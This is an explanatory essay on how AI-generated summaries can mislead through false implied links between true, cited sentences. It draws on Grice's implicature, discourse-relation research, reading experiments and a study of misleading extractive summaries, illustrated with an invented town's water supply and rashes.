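# False implications from true, cited statements in AI-generated summaries

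## What a summary states and what it implies

People use language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, to summarize long documents, and many products attach a citation to each sentence of the summary. Such a summary can mislead even when every sentence is true and supported by its citation, because readers can infer false connections between the sentences.

### An invented example

Take an invented town called Alder. A generated summary of its local news reads:

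> Alder switched its water supplier on 1 March [A]. Skin rashes at its clinic have doubled, to 40 cases a month [B]. Birch and Cedar, two towns nearby, report more rashes too [C].

All three sentences are supported, meaning each follows from its cited source. Source A dates the switch to 1 March. Source B reports that Alder's clinic counted 20 rash cases in January and 40 in March. Source C is a survey of 30 other towns in which Birch and Cedar both reported a rise in cases.

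A reader is likely to also believe that the rashes increased after the switch, that the switch caused them, and that rashes are spreading through the region. Each of these beliefs is an implied link. An implied link is a relation of cause, order, identity or general pattern that the reader infers between stated facts but the text does not state.

The sources support none of these implications. The clinic says the rise began in mid-February, about two weeks before the switch, so the implied order is false. The clinic also attributes the rise to caterpillars, which contradicts the implication that the water caused it. The dates alone would not have ruled out the water, since the new supply could have worsened a rise that had already begun. Birch and Cedar were the only towns of the 30 to report a rise, and neither had changed supplier. Two towns in 30 are weak evidence of a regional trend but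 do not rule one out, so that implication is unsupported rather than false.

### Why readers infer more than a text states

An implicature is something a text leads its reader to infer without stating it. The term comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) starts from the observation that talk is not normally "a succession of disconnected remarks". People in a conversation share some purpose, and each expects the other's remarks to serve it at the point where they come. Grice called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in maxims under four headings. A speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

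Hearers assume that a speaker is meeting these expectations even when his literal words seem not to, and so they infer extra meaning. In one of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but his remark would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut. The driver has no reason to think him unhelpful, so the driver concludes that the garage is open, or at least may be. In Grice's general pattern, a speaker who says *p* implicates *q* if he could not be cooperating unless he thought *q*, knows that the hearer can see this, and does nothing to stop the hearer from thinking *q*. Hearers may grasp the implication intuitively, but Grice required that it also be possible to reach it by an argument of this kind.

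Written statements carry implications too. Another of Grice's examples is a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance at tutorials. Both compliments may be true, but the reader still concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy, because a teacher who had anything better to report would have reported it.

The maxims explain all the links in the Alder summary. A reader who assumes that everything in a short text about rashes is relevant connects the rashes to the change of water supplier. A reader who assumes that the writer is orderly takes the events to have happened in the order they are told. Readers also expect a writer who knew that 28 of 30 towns had reported no rise to say so, so they take Birch and Cedar as examples of a wider pattern.

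Grice pointed out that what a speaker says may be true while what he implicates is false. On his account, rewording seldom removes the implicature, because it usually depends on the content more than the phrasing. "Alder has a new water company, and its clinic now sees twice as many rashes" still suggests that the switch is to blame. The exception is an implicature that depends on how something is told, such as the order of the sentences. Grice also noted that an implicature can be indefinite. One reader of the Alder summary may suppose that the new water irritates the skin, another that the changeover stirred up dirt in the pipes. Both blame the switch, but no single sentence captures exactly what either of them inferred.

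Philosophers and linguists still argue about whether the maxims explain how people draw implicatures, but they agree that people draw them, and experiments on readers have measured some of these inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry lists several objections to the theory, including that it predicts implicatures nobody draws. It also describes a rival school, relevance theory, which replaces the maxims with one principle of communicative efficiency.

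### Relations between neighbouring sentences

Linguists study the same inferences by analyzing the text. A discourse relation is how one sentence relates to another, such as by cause, contrast or sequence. Connectives such as "because", "but" and "then" state these relations, but writers often leave them out. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025), a set of tests of how well language models follow a text, illustrates this with a short story in which Kim pushes Mary and Mary falls. Readers infer that the push came first and caused the fall, and that a school in the story is the one Kim and Mary regularly attend, although the story states none of this.

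The Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with discourse relations marked by hand, gives an idea of how common such gaps are. According to *The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual* (Prasad, Miltsakaki and colleagues, 2007), if two neighbouring sentences in a paragraph had no connective between them but the annotators could infer a relation, they wrote in the connective that expressed it best. For example, they put "so" between a sentence about building projects that will add 11,795 hotel rooms to Las Vegas and the next sentence, about the nearly 18,000 new jobs the county will have at 1.5 jobs a room.

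Across the collection, the annotators marked 18,459 connectives written by the journalists and supplied another 16,053 where the journalists had used none. In 5,210 other pairs of sentences, the second only added something about a person or thing in the first, and in 624 some other wording already expressed the relation. The remaining 254 pairs, about 1% of those without a connective, had no relation. The manual's successor, *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (Prasad, Webber and colleagues, 2019), sums up the project's underlying idea that a discourse relation can lie in a connective "or simply in the adjacency of two sentences".

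These figures describe edited newspaper prose, in which writers put one sentence after another for a reason. Readers used to such prose will look for a reason in a generated summary too, but there may not be one when neighbouring sentences come from separate documents, as in the Alder summary.

A single sentence can also imply more than it states. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence is still compatible with the facts, but Chan and colleagues class it as misleading, their term for content that is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported.

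A connective makes the relation between two facts easier to check. If the Alder summary had read "Rashes have doubled because the town switched its water supplier", the causal relation would be explicit, and a checker could look for it in source B and see that it isn't there. Grice would have hesitated to say that a connective states the relation, since he held that a speaker who calls someone "an Englishman" and "therefore, brave" indicates that the bravery follows from being English without, strictly, saying so. But "therefore" still commits the speaker to that relation, and a checker can point to the word.

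### Cancellation

The pattern of reasoning that Grice described includes the step that the speaker "has done nothing to stop me thinking that *q*". Often the speaker could easily have done so by cancelling the implicature, which means adding a statement that withdraws or weakens it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry gives a version of the garage example in which the passer-by adds "but I don't know whether it is open" and so no longer implicates that it is. Nothing he said before becomes false, and he does not contradict himself. A logical consequence can't be cancelled in this way. Nobody can say that rashes have doubled from 20 cases and then add, without contradiction, that there are still 20.

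Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, treat unstated causal relations between sentences as implicatures of this kind and define both notions by probabilities. Let G(*b* | *c*, *u*) be the probability that the parties to an exchange mutually give to a belief *b* in context *c* after the utterance *u*. Then *u* implicates *b* if

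G(*b* | *c*, *u*) > G(not-*b* | *c*, *u*),

and a later utterance *v* cancels the implicature if

G(*b* | *c*, *u*, *v*) < G(*b* | *c*, *u*).

One of their newspaper examples concerns Fuji apples. The article describes extensive research on the apple and strains meant to age as gracefully as Granny apples, so a reader infers that Fujis last as long as Grannies. A cancelling sentence adds that flaws in the experimental controls now cast doubt on the apple's longevity. When the researchers asked people to rate how likely such beliefs were, the average rating was lower with the cancelling sentence for nine in ten of the newspaper items.

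The second inequality requires only that the reader's confidence in the belief fall, so a sentence can count as a cancellation and still leave the reader thinking the belief more likely than not. In the Alder summary, "The cause is not yet certain" would probably lower a reader's confidence that the water was to blame without removing it. "The rise began in mid-February, before the switch, and the clinic blames caterpillars" would lower it much more, and sources A and B contained all the information in that sentence.

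### Atomic claims and claim-by-claim checking

Most people can't check a long generated text with many sources as a whole. Citations are meant to let a person, or a language model weaker than the one that wrote the text, compare one statement at a time with one passage. The usual unit is the atomic claim, a short statement that carries one piece of information and can be judged alone. Claim-by-claim checking means splitting a text into atomic claims, checking each against a source, and scoring the text by the share of claims that the sources support. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of methods for detecting unsupported statements in generated text, a typical claim is that Nike's apparel units in North America declined by high single digits, and the possible labels are "Fully Supported" and "Not Fully Supported". The Alder summary splits into about six claims: that the town switched its water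 supplier, that it did so on 1 March, that rashes at the clinic have doubled, that they have reached 40 cases a month, that nearby Birch reports more rashes, and that nearby Cedar does. None of the six is about order, cause or spread, and the sources support them all, so the summary scores 100%. *SoK* (2026), a survey, notes that splitting a text can preserve its truth without preserving its implicatures.

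### Invented facts, omissions and intent

Most public worry about generated text concerns invented facts, often called hallucinations. If the summary had given 60 cases a month, or a third town that the survey never covered, a checker could have found the false statement by reading source B or C. But a summary can imply a false link without stating anything false, and even without any new wording. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) documents misleading extractive summaries, which consist only of sentences or phrases copied from the source.

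Omission is harder to separate from false implication, because every summary omits nearly everything and false links often depend on what is missing. An omission contributes to a false implication when it helps lead the reader to believe something untrue. If the Alder summary had ended after its first sentence, a reader would know nothing about rashes or caterpillars but would not be wrong about them. The fullummary misleads because it leaves out the caterpillars while its other sentences suggest another cause. It needed only the few facts that would have blocked the false inferences, since restoring everything left out would defeat the purpose of a summary.

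A true statement can also create a false belief that nobody intended. Philosophers who write about misleading usually have a deliberate speaker in mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. If she does have to work but knows that she is going anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him. According to the same entry, people can also mislead by accident. A man who says that some athletes smoke, without realising that this suggests not all of them do, may mislead his hearers.

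Grice's own definition is harder to apply to generated text, since it requires a speaker who expects the hearer to be able to work out what he implicates, and whether a language model expects anything is debatable. Defining implicature by what the text leads its reader to infer avoids that debate. A resident of Alder who stops drinking the tap water after reading the summary has drawn the same false conclusion whether a campaigner or a program arranged the sentences.

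## How readers infer cause and order from neighbouring statements

People who read "John dropped the glass. It broke" infer that the glass broke immediately after John dropped it, and because he dropped it. The grammar of the two sentences doesn't specify any of this. "They planted an acorn. It grew" has the same form, but readers assume that some time passed before the acorn grew. Wilson and Sperber (1998), in *Pragmatics and time*, use such pairs to show that a theory has to explain how readers infer the order of the events, the interval between them and the causal relation.

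Readers assume that the second sentence is related to the first, infer the relation that best fits the words and their knowledge of the world, and add it to what they remember. *Causal inference* (Wei and Knoeferle, 2023), a review of psychological research, reports that people understand and remember causally connected events better, and are more likely to store the members of a causal chain together. A reader who stores the new water supplier and the rashes together remembers one story about Alder, although the sources report two separate ones.

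### Implicature and the word "and"

Grice held that the English word "and" means no more than it does in logic, where "*p* and *q*" is true whenever both parts are. "Peter left and Mary got angry" also suggests that Peter left first, and perhaps that his leaving upset Mary. "Peter left. Mary got angry" suggests the same, so the suggestion must come from something other than the word "and". Grice traced it to his maxim that speakers should be orderly.

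The linguist Stephen Levinson proposed a procedure by which hearers move from order to cause. As Wilson and Sperber describe it, a hearer of "*p* and *q*" first tries the reading "*p* and then *q*". If that works, he tries "*p* and therefore *q*", and if that works too, he tries "*p*, and *p* is the cause of *q*". Someone who follows this procedure with "Alder switched its water supplier and skin rashes have doubled" finds that each reading works and concludes that the switch caused the increase in rashes.

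There are counterexamples. In "Susan is underage and can't drink", both parts are true at the same time, so a hearer who had to infer "and then" before "and therefore" would never infer a cause. Hearers still take Susan's age to be the reason she can't drink. In "The glass broke. John dropped it", the result is stated before the cause, but readers easily work out the real order. Wilson and Sperber also doubt that a separate rule about order is needed. Such a rule can't explain why readers assume the glass broke on landing and not ten years later. Readers infer that from what they know about glass, and they can use the same knowledge to work out which event came first.

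The reversed reading mostly disappears when a writer joins the sentences with "and". "The glass broke and John dropped it" does not normally suggest that the drop broke the glass. A summariser that merges two sentences this way can therefore remove a correct reading that the separate sentences allowed.

Wilson and Sperber also disagree with Grice about whether these inferences are part of what a speaker says. Their example is the advice "If someone leaves a manhole uncovered and you break your leg, sue." People wouldn't take this to cover a leg broken on a ski slope the following week. The condition is met only if the uncovered manhole caused the injury, so Wilson and Sperber count the causal relation as part of what the speaker says. On their view, a text that leads readers to infer the wrong cause may be false, while Grice would call it true but misleading. On both views, readers have to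 infer the causal relation.

### Rules that knowledge can override

In *Discourse Relations and Defeasible Knowledge*, Lascarides and Asher compare two texts with the same grammar. Readers of "Max stood up. John greeted him" infer that the events happened in the order told, but readers of "Max fell. John pushed him" infer that the push came first. To explain the difference, Lascarides and Asher propose a set of defeasible rules, which hold unless something overrides them.

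Let *a* and *b* be two sentences in the order of telling, let *e*(*a*) and *e*(*b*) be the events they describe, and let ">" mean "then normally". Narration is the relation in which the second event follows on from the first. The narration rule and the pushing rule are both defaults:

- *b* relates to *a* > Narration(*a*, *b*)
- *b* relates to *a*, and *e*(*a*) is *x* falling, and *e*(*b*) is *y* pushing *x* > *e*(*b*) caused *e*(*a*)

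Two further principles have no exceptions:

- If Narration(*a*, *b*), then *e*(*a*) came before *e*(*b*).
- If *e*(*b*) caused *e*(*a*), then *e*(*a*) did not come before *e*(*b*).

Only the narration rule applies to standing up and greeting, so the reader concludes that Max stood up first. Both defaults apply to falling and pushing, and they conflict, because Max can't have fallen before the push that made him fall. In the logic, the more specific default then takes precedence. This is the pushing rule, because it covers only falls and pushes, while the narration rule covers any two related sentences. Similarly, someone who knows that birds normally fly and that penguins normally don't will conclude that a penguin doesn't fly. If neither default is more specific, the reader draws no conclusion. Lascarides and Asher's example is Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, on the assumption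 that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not.

In the Alder summary, rules of this kind all suggest that the switch came before the rashes. The summary mentions the switch first, and a reader who knows that bad water can irritate skin has a causal rule that supports the same order. Nothing in the summary triggers a more specific rule. The clinic's statement that the rise began in mid-February would have overridden the inferred order, but it appears only in source B.

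In Levinson's account, hearers infer the order of events first and then look for a cause. For Lascarides and Asher, knowledge of causes can determine the order, and Grice's maxim is the default when readers have no knowledge that overrides it. Their account explains when a writer can safely describe events out of order. "Max fell. John pushed him" does not mislead, because readers know that a push can cause a fall. "Max stood up. John greeted him" would mislead if the greeting had come first, because readers know nothing that would lead them to reverse the order.

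The default rules are also easier to apply to generated text than Grice's account, because they require only a reader who takes the sentences to be related somehow, not a speaker with intentions. But this approach needs many rules about particular kinds of event, and Lascarides and Asher concede that the one about falling and pushing may look very specific.

### Reading experiments with pairs of sentences

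If readers search for a causal relation, a pair of sentences should take longer to read when the relation is harder to find. Wei and Knoeferle describe experiments in which people read "The next day his body was covered with bruises" after different first sentences. They read it fastest when the first sentence said that Joey's big brother punched him again and again, more slowly when it said that Joey fell off his bike, and slowest when it said that he went to a neighbour's house to play.

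Experimental evidence suggests that readers reason about causes, rather than only associating words such as "punched" and "bruises". *The Processing of Causal and Hierarchical Relations in Semantic Memory* measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger for words less related to what came before. With the association between the words held constant, the response was smallest for directly causal pairs, larger for indirectly causal pairs and largest for pairs without a causal relation.

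These measurements show that readers are sensitive to causal relations, but readers may not settle on one until the text forces a choice. *No cost for canceling causal inferences* (Duff, Anand and Rysling, 2023) tested this by measuring how long 128 people spent on each word of short stories. In one story, Sally votes for a candidate who has either "a progressive platform" or "a large mustache". Readers slowed down at details that made poor reasons, such as the moustache, which suggests that they expected to hear why Sally had voted as she did. They did so even when the sentence had already given her real reason, that the candidate's name came first on the ballot. If readers had firmly concluded that she voted for the platform, they should have slowed down when the real reason came after it, but they showed no extra delay. Two further experiments, with 71 and 80 readers, put the vote and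 the platform in separate sentences. They gave no clear evidence of an early causal inference and again found no delay when the real reason appeared.

Duff, Sasaki and Altshuler (2025) did later find such a delay, in *Incremental interpretation of discourse coherence*. They wrote 60 short stories around sentence pairs such as "Phil sued Liz. She defaced his shop on Tuesday, with red paint." When they asked 30 English speakers which event had probably happened first, about 75% of the answers chose the event in the second sentence. Readers apparently took the vandalism as the reason for the lawsuit. When the story continued with "because his lawsuit was cruel", the preference reversed.

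The researchers then took the 24 stories with the strongest effect and had 90 people read them phrase by phrase. Readers took about 60 milliseconds longer (95% interval 34 to 82) to read the end of the "because" clause than they did when the phrase "in response" had already made the order clear, and about 20 milliseconds longer to read the next phrase. Some of this delay may come from the difficulty of an unexpected relation, but a comparison within the experiment put that difficulty well below 60 milliseconds. Readers had probably settled on an order and had to revise it. They seem to have settled on it only at the end of the second sentence, because "in response" caused no clear delay when it was the first sign in that sentence that the vandalism came later.

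The delay doesn't show whether readers had to revise the cause or only the order, since the two changed together. Duff and his co-authors suggest that no delay was found earlier because those stories pointed less strongly to one reading, or because the readers paid less attention. If so, readers believe an implied link more firmly when the text suggests it more strongly. The 75% may not hold for ordinary prose, since the researchers deliberately chose verbs, such as "sued", that make readers expect an explanation.

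Small changes of wording can slightly weaken a causal reading. Rohde, Tyler and Carlson (2017), in *Form and function*, used sentences such as one in which a professor notes that a student teacher did not look confident "and the students were poorly behaved", with or without a second "that" after "and". The second "that" makes the remarks sound more like separate items on a list. When 37 people rated how likely it was that the first fact had caused the second, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.21 without the extra word and 3.08 with it. A second group of 37 saw both versions side by side. They chose the version without the extra "that" 79% of the time when asked which was more likely to mean that one fact caused the other, and the version with it 80% of the time when asked which was more likely to mean that the facts were unrelated. Someone reading a summary sees only one version,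 so the small difference in the ratings is a better guide to the word's effect there.

Readers may infer a cause even when the connective between two statements signals a different relation. *How Robust Is Discourse Processing for Native Readers* reports an experiment with French sentences in which a wrongly used "but" slowed reading without slowing answers to later questions about the text. This may mean that readers inferred a causal relation despite the "but", although the researchers advise caution.

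### Experiments on "is associated with"

Scientists write that one thing "is associated with" another to avoid claiming a cause, but readers may not find the phrase neutral. In a small preliminary study for *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, 44 people rated how strongly various phrases expressed a causal relation. Based on their ratings, the researchers classed "co-occurs with" as neutral and "is associated with" as weakly causal.

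Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, tested the phrase "is associated with" using invented words, so that readers could not rely on background knowledge. In their first study, 200 people read statements such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" and chose whether the first thing caused the second or the second caused the first. They chose the second thing as the cause about 77% of the time. The figure was 62% when letters replaced the invented words.

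The second study, with another 200 people, added statements of the form "X is associated with a higher risk of Y", along with versions about lower risks and about probabilities. Between 82% and 94% of the answers to these, depending on the wording, made X the cause, reversing the preference found in the first study. The plain "X is associated with Y" produced no significant preference this time, and the researchers suspect that the more causal-sounding statements around it were the reason.

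People forced to choose between two causes would give a causal answer even if they saw no cause, so the third study gave 100 people the further option that a third factor caused both things and that they were not directly related. Most people still made X the cause when the statement mentioned a risk or probability, so that reading looks stable. For the plain statement, most chose the third factor. The 47% who chose a direction tended to make X the cause, the opposite of the first study, so the direction people infer from a plain association seems unstable. None of the studies let people answer that the statement leaves the matter open, so they are better evidence of which cause readers prefer than of how many readers infer one.

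In *The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language*, Lassiter and Franke (2024) looked for the features of wording that lead people to choose "A causes B" or "B causes A". They ran three experiments, with 203, 221 and 413 people, and showed each person one statement before asking them to choose.

| Statement | Chose B as the cause |
|---|---|
| A is associated with B | 68% |
| A and B are associated | 30% |
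| Speaking of A, it is associated with B | 54% |
| Speaking of B, A is associated with it | 68% |
| The drug A is associated with B | 12% |
| A is associated with the drug B | 89% |
| The disease A is associated with B | 83% |
| A is associated with the disease B | 52% |

Lassiter and Franke expected readers to treat the grammatical subject as the topic and to assume that the writer was explaining its cause. "A and B are associated" singles out neither thing, so this preference should have faded. Instead, readers tended to take A as the cause, perhaps because English speakers tend to name causes before effects, in phrases like "cause and effect". The "Speaking of" versions, meant to change the topic explicitly, did not shift the answers as predicted. Readers' knowledge of the things themselves had the largest effect, and when people knew that one was a drug, nearly nine in ten took it to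 be the cause, wherever it stood in the sentence.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Lexical Preferences, Causal Inference, and QUDs*, Goodwin and Hawkins suggest that the preference depends partly on the verb phrase. People may have learned that writers who use "associated with" often put the cause last. When they tested other verb phrases, the preference varied in strength but never reversed. Asking about effects instead of causes made no significant difference.

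To test whether people would also act on such a statement, Lassiter and Franke asked about 400 more people to imagine a space colony that lives on a plant called xeliherb, and to decide whether to grow a second plant, ralocrop, as well. Some read in a science team's report that high yields of xeliherb were "associated with" the presence of ralocrop. Others read that the yield had been high whenever the colonists grew both, and a third group read about the association along with a warning that there was no evidence of a causal effect. In the version that mentioned a cost to growing ralocrop, people who read only about the association chose to grow both plants more often than those who also read the warning. The difference was in the same direction but less conclusive in the version without a cost. Neither version showed a clear difference between people who read only about the association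 and those who read that the yield had been high whenever the colonists grew both.

The experiment can't rule out that merely mentioning ralocrop made people think it might help, and that the warning then changed some of their minds. That possibility matters as much for the Alder summary as the intended result does, because the summary just mentions the water and the rashes together.

The texts used in these experiments differ considerably from a generated summary. The association studies used single sentences that state a statistical relation, such as "X is associated with Y", but the Alder summary states no relation, so these studies support the claim about separate sentences only indirectly. The experiments on sentence pairs come closer, but they used stories, mostly about people with obvious motives, rather than factual reports with a citation after each sentence.

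### Is the inference rational?

*Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* calls inferring causation from correlation arguably the most widespread error in science literature, classrooms and media reports. Lassiter and Franke, however, defend readers who make this inference. They cite a sign on elevator doors at the University of Edinburgh that tells people to take the stairs and adds that active adults have greater cognitive function. The second statement would also be true if clever people simply liked exercise, but then it would be no reason to take the stairs, and the writer evidently offered it as one. A reader who concludes that exercise helps the mind has therefore understood the sign correctly, whether or not the claim is true.

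The same defence covers neighbouring sentences in edited prose, where a writer has usually put two facts together for a reason. How far it extends to a generated summary can be put as a calculation. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a link, given that two facts stand together = prior odds of a link × P(together | link) / P(together | no link).

Suppose a resident of Alder starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the water and the rashes are linked. If a journalist is ten times as likely to put the two facts together when there is a link as when there isn't, seeing them together raises the odds to 10 to 9, slightly better than even. If a program puts together any two recent facts about the town, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. These numbers are invented, and the ratio for a real summariser is probably somewhere in between, since language models learn from prose in which neighbouring sentences are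 related. The resident reasons well in both cases, and goes wrong only if he raises his odds as much for a program as he would for a journalist.

Telling readers never to infer causes from such statements would be a poor remedy. *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology* reports that students often make the opposite error of concluding that a correlation rules out a causal relation.

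### Selected facts and opinions

Some evidence also suggests that selected true statements can move opinion as far as false ones. In a randomised experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025, *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*) used language models to write articles with a positive or negative slant. Some contained only selected facts from mainstream media accounts, while others contained exaggerations or fabrications. The lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the selected facts did. The researchers chose the slant deliberately and measured general attitudes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from readers inferring false links between the facts and how much came from the facts being mostly good or mostly bad.

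The result may not hold for every kind of belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could persuade people of conspiracy theories in conversation, and that instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less successful. This may be because few true facts support a conspiracy theory, whereas most public subjects have plenty of true facts on either side. The Alder summary is closer to the second case, since a date and a count of rashes were enough to cast suspicion on the water.

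## How selecting and merging true statements creates false links

A program can create the same kind of suspicion without anyone intending to. When it summarises a text, it keeps a few statements, drops the rest and places the remaining ones together. This can create a false link when the program deletes the text between two sentences, keeps a pronoun or connective but drops what it referred to, joins facts about different people or things, or lists a few cases that read as a general pattern.

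Extractive summaries show the effect of selection alone, because the systems that produce them only copy text from the source. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal searched 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 extractive systems from the same 100 news articles, for anything that could mislead a reader. These systems are now mainly of historical interest, since language models write their own sentences, but their errors show how deleting text can mislead readers.

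### Deleting the text between two sentences

The text between two sentences in an article often explains how they are related. If a summariser deletes that text, the two sentences end up next to each other, and readers look for a direct relation between them.

One of the 100 articles describes a steak-eating contest in Texas. Football players and professional wrestlers competed in teams of two against Molly Schuyler, a 124-pound mother of four, who competed alone. Schuyler ate three 72-ounce steaks, more than 13 pounds of meat, in 20 minutes and far outpaced her rivals.

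One system's summary consisted of three sentences, one about the players and wrestlers, one about the contest not being close, and one about the 13 pounds. Someone who reads only these may well conclude that the players and wrestlers won easily and ate the 13 pounds. The system copied all three sentences exactly and kept them in order. This happens because the summary mentions only one set of competitors, who therefore seem to be the winners. A fourth sentence naming Schuyler would have prevented the mistake.

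A summariser deletes far more when it works from several documents. The sentences about the steak contest came from one news story, but no writer had connected Alder's new water supplier with its rashes before the program did.

Deleting words within a sentence can cause a different kind of error, a false statement that a checker could find by reading the article. One of the 16 systems extracted clauses and phrases instead of whole sentences. In an article about newborn quintuplets, CNN wrote that early news reports had called the Busby girls the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States, then added that a user had pointed out clippings about five girls born in San Antonio in 1959. The summary kept only the words "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets", which is false. A system that copies whole sentences would have kept the reference to early news reports.

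### Pronouns and connectives with the wrong neighbour

Words such as "that", "he", "but" and "so" depend on the text around them. When a summariser copies such a word but drops the sentence it depended on, readers connect the word to whatever now comes before it.

A CNN article about Mount Everest opens with the fact that most climbers who try to reach the summit don't succeed. It then explains that they leave thousands of pounds of trash, and "That's why" a group from the Indian army plans to climb up and collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system deleted the part about the trash. In its summary, "That's why" directly follows the sentence about unsuccessful climbers, so the army seems to be going because so many people fail to reach the top.

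The system that extracted clauses and phrases did worse with the same article. Its summary included these three pieces, in this order:

- the army group's plan to fetch the waste
- "More than 200 climbers have died"
- "to clean up the trash"

Read together, the last two pieces seem to say that more than 200 climbers died cleaning up trash. The deaths and the clean-ups were both real, but according to the article, the climbers died attempting to climb the peak. The system cut that part of the sentence about the deaths and replaced it with part of the next sentence, which reports that the Indian expedition isn't the first attempt to remove the trash that generations of hikers have left.

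The same summary opens with "That's why", so its readers never learn the reason for the expedition. A third system's summary included "But they do leave their trash" without the sentence about unsuccessful climbers, so readers can't tell who "they" are or what the "but" contrasts with. A gap like this may only puzzle readers, or it may lead them to guess wrong. In the researchers' example, a source says that Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple. The summary "He eats an apple" is faithful only if readers take "he" to be John.

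### How often the extractive systems misled

Earlier researchers had mostly treated these faults as problems of readability or coherence. Zhang, Wan and Bansal instead classified them as five types of unfaithfulness to the source. "Coreference" means that two expressions refer to the same person or thing.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun, or a phrase such as "the man", refers to something different from what it refers to in the article | 63 (3.9%) |
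| Incomplete coreference | A pronoun or phrase has no clear referent | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | A connective or a piece of a sentence joins falsely onto its neighbour | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | A connective or a piece of a sentence lacks the neighbour it needs | 171 (10.7%) |
| Other misleading information | The summary gives some other wrong impression, such as a different outcome or mood | 79 (4.9%) |

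At least one of the five problems appeared in 484 summaries (30.3%), and some had several. Two of the researchers and two computer science students marked the summaries over about three months, with two people marking each summary independently. The two then resolved their disagreements about coreference and discourse, but kept their separate judgments on whether the summary was otherwise misleading.

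They often disagreed on that last question. At least one of the two found a wrong impression in 149 summaries, but both did in only 79. The researchers counted only those 79, which gave a rate of 4.9%. Counting all 149 would have given 9.3%.

Most of the 30.3% comes from incomplete coreference and discourse, which the researchers considered less severe, so the figure also isn't the share of summaries that would leave a reader believing something false. The other three problems, which are more likely to produce a definite false belief, affected at most 160 summaries, or 10%. All these figures come from people who judged the summaries with the article in front of them. The study didn't test what ordinary readers concluded from a summary alone.

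The rate for incorrect discourse excludes relations between sentences unless a linking word signals them, as the researchers explain in a footnote. It therefore leaves out the purest form of the problem, in which two true sentences stand side by side and the reader supplies the relation. If one of the systems had put Alder's change of supplier next to its rashes, the pair could have counted only as "other misleading information", like the steak contest, and only if both people had formed that impression.

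The researchers gave two reasons for not annotating relations without a connective: such relations hardly appeared in their data, and annotating them would have caused a lot of ambiguity. The second reason is plausible, given the disagreement over misleading summaries. The first is surprising, because the Penn Discourse Treebank's annotators found such relations between thousands of pairs of neighbouring sentences in newspaper articles. Perhaps the researchers meant that false relations of this kind were rare. Either way, the 1.1% figure doesn't estimate how often readers of these summaries would have inferred a false link.

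The researchers decided that people would read a summary as one text, which fits the reading experiments. They had considered the possible objection that nobody should look for connections between extracted sentences at all.

### Which systems did best, and what software could detect

The simplest system, which copied the first three sentences of each article, was the safest. Those sentences usually belong together, and its summaries averaged 0.05 kinds of problem each. The two worst systems chose the text that overlapped most with a human-written summary. The one that copied whole sentences averaged 0.63, and the one that copied smaller pieces averaged 1.04. Overlap with a human summary was then the standard measure of quality, so a system could score well by making the selections most likely to mislead. Such a system would often take sentences from the middle of an article, where pronouns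 and connectives depend on earlier sentences.

Even so, the extractive systems compared well with programs of the time that wrote their own sentences. Earlier studies of the same collection of news articles had found that about 30% or 42% of those programs' summaries were unfaithful, depending on the study, although those studies counted different faults, including wrong names and facts.

The researchers also tested whether software could find the problems. They compared the scores of five existing measures with how many kinds of problem people had found in each summary. The best of the five had a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and none of the others exceeded 0.2. The researchers' own measure, ExtEval, reached 0.54. It compares what pronouns refer to in the article and in the summary, looks for pronouns with no referent and connectives whose neighbouring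 text is missing, and checks whether the summary is more positive or negative than the article.

ExtEval was much better at detecting words cut off from their context than at detecting false impressions. Its correlation with "other misleading information" was only 0.04. A program can find a "but" and check whether the sentence before it is missing, whereas no single word in the summary of the steak contest reveals the error.

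Pronouns separated from the nouns they referred to were also sometimes easy to repair. Of 32 cases that ExtEval flagged as incorrect coreference, 28 were actual errors, and a simple program corrected 16 of them by replacing the pronoun or phrase with the article's first mention of the right person or thing.

Summaries have become much more fluent since then. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that several studies found that people preferred language models' summaries to human-written ones, and that the models' summaries may contain fewer invented facts. It also cautions that some of the evidence relies on other language models as judges, which can be biased. A model that writes its own sentences can replace a stranded "he" with a name and leave out a "but" that no longer contrasts with anything. It still has to decide what to omit, so it can still leave Schuyler out of the steak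 contest. Readers may even find a fluent rewrite harder to distrust, because an unexplained "But they do leave their trash" at least shows readers that something is missing.

### Merging facts about different people

A summary can also make several people seem to be one. This happens when the program combines facts from sources that use the same name for different people. Readers who see one name followed by "he" and "his" infer that all the facts are about the same person.

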